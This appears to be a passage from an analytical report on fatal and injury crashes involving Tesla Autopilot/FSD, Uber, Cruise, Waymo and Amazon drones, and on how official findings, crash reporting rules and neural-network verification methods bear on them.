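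On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. A Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the steering wheel, and the data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest and received two years of probation in 2023.

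In Gardena and Key Largo, cars using Autopilot drove through junctions that the system was not built to handle. The Gardena driver was convicted, while a Miami jury made a large award against Tesla over the Key Largo crash. The results are consistent because the Gardena court considered only the driver's conduct, whereas the Miami jury had to compare the driver's fault with Tesla's.

### What it takes to identify the part that failed

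When a car drives into a stopped lorry, several possible causes can't be told apart from outside. The detector may have missed the lorry, or the planner may not have responded to it once detected. The planner may also have responded correctly, but the driver may have overridden its braking command with the accelerator. Or the driver may have switched the system off.

Raw sensor data show whether the lorry was visible to the car. Internal labels and predicted paths show how the software interpreted those data. The Tempe investigators needed Uber's record of these labels and paths to discover that the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history each time it changed her label. Pedal, steering and braking records separate the driver's actions from the software's. Investigators also need the exact software version, because retraining may change how the same model of car responds to the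 same scene.

The most powerful test is to replay the raw data through the software version that was running. If the replay produces the same labels and commands, engineers can correct one thing at a time, such as replacing the wrong label with the right one to see whether the planner now brakes. If it does, the wrong label affected the planner's decision, and if it still doesn't, the planner was also at fault. As with replays of school-bus stops, the result is reliable only up to the point where the corrected car would have moved differently.

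Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because the maker owns the software and, in most cases, the tools for reading the data.

### What companies must record and report

No federal rule in the United States requires a car to keep most of this evidence. Federal standards do not even require an ordinary crash recorder. If the maker installs one, it must store data such as speed, braking and accelerator position in the seconds before a crash, but it need not store camera images, detected objects or predicted paths. In the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, the module that was meant to keep the camera and radar detections stored nothing. UN rules that apply in Europe and Japan are somewhat stricter for Level 3 systems, which must log when they were on and when they prompted the driver to take over.

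Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and again after ten days, which is why Cruise filed two reports. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, so counts from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

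The reports include crashes up to 30 seconds after the driver took over, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in that time. Tesla uses a five-second window in its own safety statistics. In a letter to NHTSA, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that dangerous behaviour by the car can force a driver to take over shortly before a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A five-second window misses such a crash if the driver takes over six seconds before impact. The 30-second window is better for finding possible defects, but the fact that a crash falls within it is not evidence that the system caused the crash.

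The totals are also poor evidence of which maker's system is more dangerous. Of 11 deaths in one early batch of reports, ten involved Teslas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *11 more crash deaths are linked to automated-tech vehicles* (2022). The other involved a Ford pickup that turned out to have no automated system. Tesla's cars report crashes over the air, so the company learns of many that its rivals would not hear about, though a car may send nothing if the crash destroys its transmitter. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. According to the senators, NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. They want the agency to collect mileage and to require reports of near misses, traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles.

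Tesla withholds the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating conditions, calling them confidential business information. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a motorway and another vehicle hit it. In the Florida case, the public report records the system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as zero. The car may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, which would be a serious fault. Or the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the system may have stopped the car as designed, but in a bad place. The withheld description might show which happened. Without the software version, readers also cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

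Reports can also appear late. Three people died near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026 when a Model 3 hit an overturned lorry and a man who had stopped to help. Tesla's report did not appear until the September filings, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. NHTSA had opened an investigation in 2025 into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (18 November 2026) described another group of deaths for which the federal records are redacted.

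### The house in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that he had been using Tesla's automation. Three days later, Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported the crash and his statement, and said that the technology's role was unclear. No one outside Tesla could yet determine what that role was.

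The same day, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's word alone was not sufficient evidence, but a preliminary NTSB report dated 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed his account of the pedal. It states that Butler had engaged FSD and then overrode it with the accelerator at 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph limit.

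These data rule out the explanation that the software chose this speed while the driver did nothing, but they don't explain why his foot was on the pedal. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that Butler said he had "passed out" and that the brake pedal was never pressed in the final minutes. But The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He may have accelerated on purpose, mistaken one pedal for the other, or lost consciousness with his foot down. The difference matters in the criminal case because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness. Prosecutors charged him on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB released the data.

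If the car started from 30 mph and gained 4 metres per second each second, it needed about five seconds and 110 metres to reach 73 mph, the speed Elluswamy gave. An engineer judging Tesla could ask whether the driver monitor noticed an unconscious man in that time, and whether a car approaching the end of a street should accelerate when the pedal is fully pressed. Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla normally overrides the speed control but leaves the steering on. The preliminary report does not specify whether FSD was still steering when the car went straight on at a junction where it had to turn right.

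The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause of the Katy-area crash, as Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* explained. It expects to need 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. The Next Web's summary wrongly says the agency found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. Avila's family has sued both Butler and Tesla. The Key Largo verdict suggests that Tesla could be held liable even if the driver was pressing the accelerator.

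An earlier crash near Houston is a good reason to wait for the investigation before assigning blame. After a Model S hit a tree in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing two men, local police said they believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat (Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021)). Footage from the owner's home showed him getting into that seat. Investigators tested a similar car at the site and found that Autosteer was not available on that part of the road (NTSB 2021). The NTSB later announced that the crash recorder and damage to the steering wheel showed that both front seats had been occupied at impact. In 2023, the board attributed the crash to excessive speed and the driver's impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

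### The patrol car in Fairfield

Much less is known about the crash in Fairfield, California, shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with cones and flares after a fatal accident. Dashcam footage shows a Tesla entering the closure at motorway speed and hitting a parked patrol car. The two officers inside were seriously injured, and two others ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. The 22-year-old driver, who investigators said was not drunk, told them he had been asleep with FSD on.

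The driver's statement is the main evidence that FSD was on. He had a reason to blame the car, but he also admitted, against his own interest, that he was asleep at the wheel. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) reported on 20 October that the police had not said whether the car gave any warnings, what data they had obtained, or whether the driver would face charges. No later findings are known.

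If the logs confirm that FSD was on and the driver was asleep, the car failed both to stop for a marked closure and to get him to wake up and take over. Digital Trends points out that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, so investigators will need to know whether it was working at midnight. If FSD had switched itself off earlier, they will want to know when and how loudly it alerted him. If FSD was never on, the crash is not evidence of how well the software recognises roadworks or police cars.

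CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reported the CHP's comment that "technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility". This correctly states the law for Level 2 systems, regardless of how well the car's perception worked.

### What the main findings name

The table includes company accounts and one verdict alongside the official findings, so its rows do not all carry the same weight.

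| Case | Who decided | Named cause | Contributing factors | Learned component named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | NTSB | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver inattentive | Autopilot's design | No |
| Tempe, 2018 | NTSB | Operator did not monitor the road | Uber's safety management; Herzberg's crossing; Arizona's oversight | No |
| Mountain View, 2018 | NTSB | Autopilot steered out of its lane; driver did not respond | Weak driver monitoring | No, only the system's limitations |
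| Delray Beach, 2019 | NTSB | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver inattentive | No limits on where Autopilot works; NHTSA's failure to develop checks for such limits | No |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Jury | Driver 67 per cent at fault, Tesla 33 per cent | – | No |
| San Francisco, 2023 (first impact) | Exponent | A Nissan threw the woman into the robotaxi's path | Software did not anticipate that she might enter the lane | Prediction was learned, but not named as the cause |
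| San Antonio, 2024 | NTSB | Driver distracted | System could not detect and respond to the stopped car; the car's position | No |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | NTSB | Driver impaired and distracted | Speed; Ford's decision not to require automatic speed limits | No |
| Amazon drone, December 2024 | NTSB | False height after a software update | – | No |
| Amazon drone, February 2025 | NTSB | Drone did not keep clear of an obstacle | – | No |
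| School buses, 2025 | Waymo | Clearing the way took priority over staying stopped | A changed prediction method | Not specified |

In none of these findings did investigators blame a learned component by name, partly because they describe what a system failed to do and seldom how its engineers built it. But developers commonly use trained networks to detect stopped cars and anticipate pedestrians' paths, so the last column can't be read as a count of crashes in which learned software worked properly.

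### Whether the nearest human gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The table gives her some support, since the probable cause in all six of the NTSB's road cases includes the inattention of the person who was meant to supervise. The courts went further and convicted the operator in Tempe and the driver in Gardena.

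The NTSB's defenders can reply that in all six findings the board also cited the company's product or decisions. In Mountain View, the probable cause included Autopilot's steering. In the Tempe and Delray Beach findings, the board also criticised public bodies. Most of its recommendations go to carmakers and regulators, who can change millions of cars, while a driver can change only their own behaviour. The drivers' failures were also real, since an attentive driver in San Antonio would have had ample time to stop.

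But the NTSB does not control how others use its distinction between a cause and a contributing factor. News reports tend to repeat the first sentence of a finding, and a company can quote it in its defence. The board also cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, and NHTSA still has no standard for driver monitoring.

The available evidence also makes a driver's error easier to show than a software fault. A cabin camera or phone record can show within days that a driver was looking away, but showing that a planner ignored a detected object requires data that the maker holds and may know best how to read. The NTSB lists only the sheriff's office and Tesla as parties to the Katy investigation, not the driver or Avila's family. Better recording rules would reduce this imbalance without changing how the NTSB words its findings, and they would sometimes help the company, as the accelerator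 data did in Katy.

Individual operators are easier to prosecute than companies. A prosecutor can point to one person's glance at a phone, but a decision to remove the second operator or to allow a system on unsuitable roads usually involves many people, none of whom was in the car. Cruise faced a criminal charge for giving investigators a false report, but not for the collision. No prosecutor is known to have charged a company with causing any of the crashes in the table.

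## Would verification have prevented these failures?

Investigators and courts ask who or what caused a crash. Many researchers draw a further lesson from the same crashes, which is that developers should verify learned components before releasing them. Their argument has four premises:

- Machines with learned components have failed, and people have died or been injured.
- The failures would not have happened if the learned components had worked correctly.
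- Testing on the road or in the air could not have found the faults beforehand.
- A verification method could have found the faults or limited the harm.

Nobody disputes the deaths and injuries. Each of the other premises is true of some cases and false of others.

### How research papers describe the crashes

Two influential papers on testing neural networks cite the Williston crash in their introductions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) says the Tesla failed to recognise the trailer because of its "white color against a brightly lit sky" and its height. It adds that such cases were not in Tesla's test set and so "never showed up during testing". *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) also attributes the crash to the white truck and bright sky, and counts it among rare cases that nobody had seen before.

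This was Tesla's explanation, but NHTSA had published a different one four months before *DeepXplore* appeared. The camera software had learned to recognise vehicles from many pictures of their rear ends, so it did not treat the side of a trailer as a target. The radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. Emergency braking also required both sensors to agree, so a better camera network alone would probably not have stopped the car. The NTSB later found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. The probable cause given in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, mentions neither the sky nor the camera.

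The industry also knew about the problem. NHTSA describes a research project, completed in 2011, that tested emergency braking against targets crossing the car's path. The systems usually recognised these targets very late or not at all.

Other papers make broader claims on weaker evidence. *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2024) refers to incidents "causing fatalities and economic loss" and cites four sources: a news report about a factory robot that killed a Volkswagen worker in 2015, an article on crash counts that companies had sent to regulators, a case report on a faulty instrument in robotic surgery, and a story about a food-delivery drone. Factory arms and surgeon-controlled robots generally need no learned component to move, and the crash counts do not show what caused the crashes.

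Fulton and colleagues cite the Uber crash in Tempe and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where small modifications made a safe system unsafe. The 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down was hand-written rather than machine-learned, and it relied on a single sensor. The NTSB did not attribute the Uber crash to a small modification, although Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking might count as one.

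The slides for *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) refer more carefully to accidents "involving potential failure" of learned perception, which is about as much as the official findings support.

The best-known early proofs about neural networks were prompted by a certification problem, not an accident. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that looks up scores in a table to choose between five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for existing aircraft computers, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate it. Certifying such a system for flight requires showing that the networks do not give dangerous advice where the table gave good advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017)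 introduced a proof tool that could provide guarantees of this kind.

### Whether better components or more testing would have helped

A learned component was necessary to a failure if correct output from it would have prevented the failure. In Tempe, a correct and steady label might have been enough to make the car brake. In San Francisco, an accurate position for the pedestrian would probably have kept Cruise's car where it was. At Williston, a correct camera label would probably have changed nothing. No learned component is known to have played a part in the Amazon drones' false height readings, and outsiders cannot tell whether one played a part in the TruDi injuries.

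*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether a learned component caused a failure. The method treats the component as a black box and searches for a minimal set of its outputs that, if changed, would make a simulated run safe. If it finds such a set, those outputs caused the failure, and the changes suggest a repair. If it finds none, it gives a level of confidence that the component was not the cause. The method requires an exact model of the machine and its surroundings, which crash investigators seldom have. The researchers demonstrated it on a standard toy problem in which a small car has to climb a hill.

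Even if the machine-learned component's failure was a necessary cause of an accident, there were usually other necessary causes. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking could probably have prevented the Tempe crash.

The claim that testing could not have found the faults is weaker. Track tests had exposed the problem with crossing vehicles five years before the Williston crash. Uber's recordings of earlier drives probably contained many objects whose labels kept changing. Amazon's two drones crashed on a test range, so testing did find the fault.

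Cruise's crash fits the claim best. The company estimated that such collisions were very rare, so finding the fault through more ordinary driving would have been slow. A staged test with a dummy lying against the front of the car might have revealed it in an afternoon.

### Four approaches and what they require

| Approach | What engineers must supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of a network | The trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs | A proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time available |
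| Closed-loop reachability | The network, equations for the machine and its surroundings, and a model of the sensors | A set containing every state the machine can reach |
| Simulation search | A simulator, a range of scenes and a measurable safety condition | Examples of failures, but no proof that there are no others |
| Runtime assurance | A simple backup controller, a rule for switching to it, and readings accurate enough to apply the rule | Protection during use, as long as the backup works |

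### A proof about a tiny network

Suppose a network decides whether a car should brake. Its inputs are the speed s, in tens of metres per second, and the gap g to an obstacle, in tens of metres. It has two hidden nodes, which replace any negative number with zero (engineers call this function ReLU):

h₁ = max(0, 2s − g)

h₂ = max(0, s − g)

score = h₁ − h₂

The car brakes if the score is above zero. An engineer wants to prove that it always brakes when the speed is 19 to 21 metres per second and the gap is 10 to 30 metres. Testing can cover only some of the infinitely many combinations. Interval bounds cover all of them by calculating the lowest and highest value that each node could take.

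| Gap | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 m | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 3.2 | Not proved |
| 10 to 20 m | 1.8 to 3.2 | 0 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 3.2 | Proved |
| 20 to 30 m | 0.8 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.7 to 2.2 | Proved |

Over the full range, the lowest h₁ is 2 × 1.9 − 3 = 0.8 and the highest h₂ is 2.1 − 1 = 1.1, so the score appears to fall as low as −0.3. This is a false alarm. h₁ is lowest at a gap of 30 metres and h₂ is highest at 10 metres, so the two values cannot occur together, but interval bounds are calculated separately for each. When the engineer splits the range in half, the score stays above zero in both halves, which completes the proof.

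Like the stop-sign proof, this one assumes that the obstacle's measured position is correct, so it offers no protection if the perception software misses a trailer.

### How far such proofs reach

The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues examined had five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes each. Since each node can be on or off, a naive search could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. Their method avoided most of these cases and proved, for example, that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. One proof about a single network took 50 hours, and another attempt ran out of time. The method also found an input for which a network gave different advice from the table it was supposed to copy.

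Another property failed in 35 networks, but the researchers report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The specification had been too strict.

Tools have improved greatly since then, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural network verification an open problem. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates tighter bounds than the intervals above and splits the problem wherever they are not tight enough.

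The competition's problems are small compared with a car's perception system. They still include the ACAS Xu networks and classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, whereas a car's camera typically records a million pixels or more. Tools get at most six hours for all the questions in one benchmark, and they score nothing for a question they cannot answer in time.

Until a new version was released in 2026, the competition's standard language could not express a property that involves running the same network more than once. Engineers could not use it to specify that a network must give an object the same label in two successive frames, which is close to the requirement that Uber's software broke. They can with the new version, but they would still have to define which pairs of frames show the same object. Proofs about two copies of a network are also harder than proofs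 about one, and Katz and colleagues managed one kind of two-copy proof only on small networks.

Many proof methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. As a result, an input very close to the boundary between two answers may violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened their rules for checking counterexamples but acknowledge that such cases remain.

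### From the network to the whole machine

Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice ACAS Xu gives, but did not establish whether an aircraft that follows this advice avoids a collision.

Closed-loop reachability checks whether a machine controlled by a neural network could collide with something during a given period. A tool starts with every possible starting state, works out every command the network might give, and applies the equations of motion to find every state the machine could be in a short time later. It then repeats the process from those states. If none of the sets of states includes a collision, the machine is safe for the period covered.

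The sets tend to grow. Suppose a car is 50 to 52 metres from an obstacle and travelling towards it at a constant 19 to 20 metres per second. One second later, the gap is between 30 and 33 metres, so the uncertainty has grown from two metres to three. Tools also usually round each set outwards to a simpler shape, which adds states the car cannot reach. After enough steps, the set may include a collision that cannot happen.

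Verification is much harder when a system uses a camera, because engineers also need a model of the image the camera would record from every position. Fulton and colleagues point out that existing tools each cover only half of the problem. Tools for physical systems typically handle 10 to 15 equations of motion over time, while tools for image networks handle very large inputs but don't model change over time.

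### Searching simulations for failures

Developers who test the whole car in simulation don't have to specify what a pedestrian looks like. They choose a measurable condition, such as keeping at least two metres from every person, and record the smallest margin in each run. If the car gets no closer than 3.5 metres, the margin is 1.5 metres, but if it gets as close as 1.2 metres, the margin is −0.8 metres and the car has failed. A search program changes the scene step by step to reduce the margin, which usually finds failures faster than random testing.

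Seshia's slides describe such a search, in which a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulations violated the safety condition. The researchers then repeated seven cases on a track. Scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track 62.5 per cent of the time, and safe ones were safe there 93.5 per cent of the time. The software had lost track of the pedestrian several times, a weakness that also mattered in San Francisco.

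Although these percentages come from a few scenarios, they suggest that simulation is good enough for choosing track tests but not for replacing them. More than a third of the cases that were unsafe in simulation turned out to be safe on the track, and a few that had been safe in simulation were unsafe there.

Developers can derive test conditions from traffic law. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to turn the Texas driving handbook into test scenarios. They found that one research system failed to stop at a stop sign and another did not respond to a pedestrian crossing the road. A developer could also turn the rule about stopped school buses into test scenarios.

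Some methods of searching for errors need no written requirement. *DeepXplore* compares several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. *DeepTest* adds rain, fog or brighter light to an image and checks that the steering stays roughly the same. Both found thousands of errors, but neither method would necessarily have caught the fault behind the Williston crash. If all the networks have learned to recognize only the rear ends of vehicles, they may all miss the side of a trailer and so agree. A network that misses the trailer in both dim and bright light would also pass *DeepTest*'s check for consistency.

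### A simpler controller as a backup

In runtime assurance, a complex controller drives the machine while a simpler one stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the machine enters a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. Seshia's slides cite SOTER, a framework that builds on an older version of this idea, the Simplex architecture.

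The backup needs its own reliable information. If both controllers use the same faulty object list, the backup will miss the same pedestrian.

The factory emergency braking system that Uber switched off in Tempe had its own radar and was close to such a backup. Developers also have to check how often a backup brakes for objects that aren't there.

### Safety cases and standards

No single method can verify a whole car, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It begins with a broad claim, such as "the robotaxi does not injure people after a collision", which the developer divides into narrower claims, for example that the car detects contact, works out where the person is and stays still when unsure. Each narrower claim needs evidence from proofs, tests or records of use. If an assessor had asked Cruise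 for evidence that its car could work out where a person was, they might have discovered how unreliable the car's estimate was.

Several standards guide this work:

- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for autonomous products, including self-driving cars. It lists topics the developer must address but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests. Koopman led the drafting.
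- **ISO 21448**, the standard on gaps in specifications and limits of technology, asks developers to search for unknown dangerous situations as well as testing known ones.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for learned components, the quality of their training data and monitoring after release. A PAS is a preliminary specification that can later become a full standard.

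Safety cases address the causes of these crashes better than a proof about one network does, because they also cover human supervisors, maintenance and software changes. Their weakness is that the developer usually writes them, and a persuasive one may rest on a false assumption, such as that an operator will watch the road for hours. Independent assessment helps only if the assessors can see the evidence and the company has to respond to their objections.

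### Which method might have caught which failure

The table matches the main incidents with a suitable method and the requirement that engineers would have had to write first.

| Incident | Method that might have caught it | Specification it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Williston and Delray Beach | Track tests with crossing lorries | Brake for vehicles across the lane, or do not operate where vehicles can cross |
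| Mountain View | Simulation search at motorway exits | Never steer out of the lane without a planned lane change |
| Tempe | Checks on recorded drives; Volvo's braking as a backup | Keep an object's history when its label changes; avoid every object, whatever its label |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia | Tests of the car, driver monitor and road together | Alert the driver early enough to stop within the visible distance |
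| Rimrock | Runtime assurance that reduces speed | Always be able to stop within the visible distance |
| Tongling | Track tests with roadworks | Brake for any solid obstacle in the lane |
| San Francisco | Proof about the fallback code; staged collisions | After hitting anything not known to be a vehicle, stay still until a person has checked |
| School buses | Replay of recorded stops; proof about the order of priorities | Stay stopped while the bus is signalling, whatever other goals apply |
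| Amazon drones, December 2024 | Simulated sensor faults | No single false reading may stop the motors in flight |
| Amazon drones, Tolleson | Review of the safety case | Do not fly a route if an obstacle could have gone up since the last check |
| TruDi | Tests on scans that specialists have outlined | Show each artery within a stated distance of its true position |

None of the entries in the table requires a proof about a trained network. The two proofs it lists concern rules that engineers probably wrote by hand. In most of the other cases, fairly ordinary tests could have exposed the problem once somebody had thought of the requirement. Nobody has established that the TruDi software failed, though, so the test in that entry could only show whether the software makes dangerous errors.

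The table was also written with hindsight. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could have written thousands of plausible requirements, and nothing marked this one as the most urgent. But they already knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks.

### Whether the real failures lay in requirements and organisation

Critics can object that verification begins too late, after the requirements have been written. Leahy and colleagues call precise, consistent and complete requirements a "necessary prerequisite" for verifying an autonomous system. Uber's system had no explicit goal for jaywalkers, and Ford's monitor counted a glance of a fifth of a second as looking at the road. A verification tool could have confirmed that both systems did what their designers had specified.

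Supporters of verification can reasonably reply that it would have helped in part, because engineers have to write down what they are trying to prove. A failed proof may then show that the requirement is wrong, as with the property that 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated. Uber might also have found the flaw in its emergency braking rules by writing down "the car never hits an object in its lane" and searching for violations.

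The reply does not cover how the companies were run. A proof would not have led Uber to put a second operator back in its car or Cruise to tell regulators about the dragging. A safety case can include staffing and reporting, but it works only if managers are willing to delay a launch when evidence is missing. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for writing down requirements and testing against them than for any particular proof technique.

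### What incidents cannot say about rates

Another objection is that a list of accidents does not show how many trips ended safely or how many people human drivers would have killed on the same roads. Ten crashes would be alarming over a million miles but remarkably few over a hundred billion.

The rate of a rare event is hard to establish. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Fulton and colleagues cite, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how safe they are. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the same fleet would need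 about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to show that its death rate is 20 per cent lower than the human rate.

Fleets are now much larger. If the 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's July 2026 recall each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about two years. The 11 billion miles would still take nearly 80 years, and Waymo would have changed the software many times by then.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo can already compare its injury crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues did this in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same cities, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 99 per cent. They also estimated a 92 per cent reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

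This is substantial evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers would on similar trips. But the company's employees did the analysis, and the human figures depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes. The researchers adjusted for this, and the result for minor injuries depends on the size of the adjustment. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

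Koopman has argued that Waymo has not driven far enough to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and a simple calculation supports him. By September 2025, Waymo had reported about 127 million driverless miles. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, average drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 25 per cent chance of causing none.

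A low overall injury rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses while their injury record was good, and engineers could repair the fault without knowing whether human drivers did worse. Individual incidents help engineers find out what to fix, but one alarming crash does not show that people would be safer if the whole fleet stopped. Overall rates help people decide whether the cars should be on the road.

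### The modelled human driver in Santa Monica

A collision in January 2026 shows how much a comparison with human drivers can depend on its assumptions. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of vehicles near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of one of the vehicles and ran into the road from behind a large one. The Waymo braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

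Waymo said that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit the child and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. The NTSB has not published an impact speed or assessed the model.

The result depends heavily on the modelled driver's reaction time. If both braked at 7 m/s², the Waymo car started braking about 3.6 metres before the impact and the modelled driver 1.3 metres before, a difference that a car travelling at 17 mph covers in 0.3 seconds. Attentive people's reaction times vary by at least that much, so some would have done considerably better than the modelled driver and others worse.

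The comparison also assumes that the human would have approached at 17 mph. Under constant braking over a given distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's account, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car travelling at 15 mph has a squared speed of 225, so it would have stopped just before reaching the child if it had braked equally hard from the same point. Waymo's car may have reacted faster than a person would have, but that doesn't settle whether its specification should have required a lower speed beside a queue of parents dropping off children. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account, and NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the collision.
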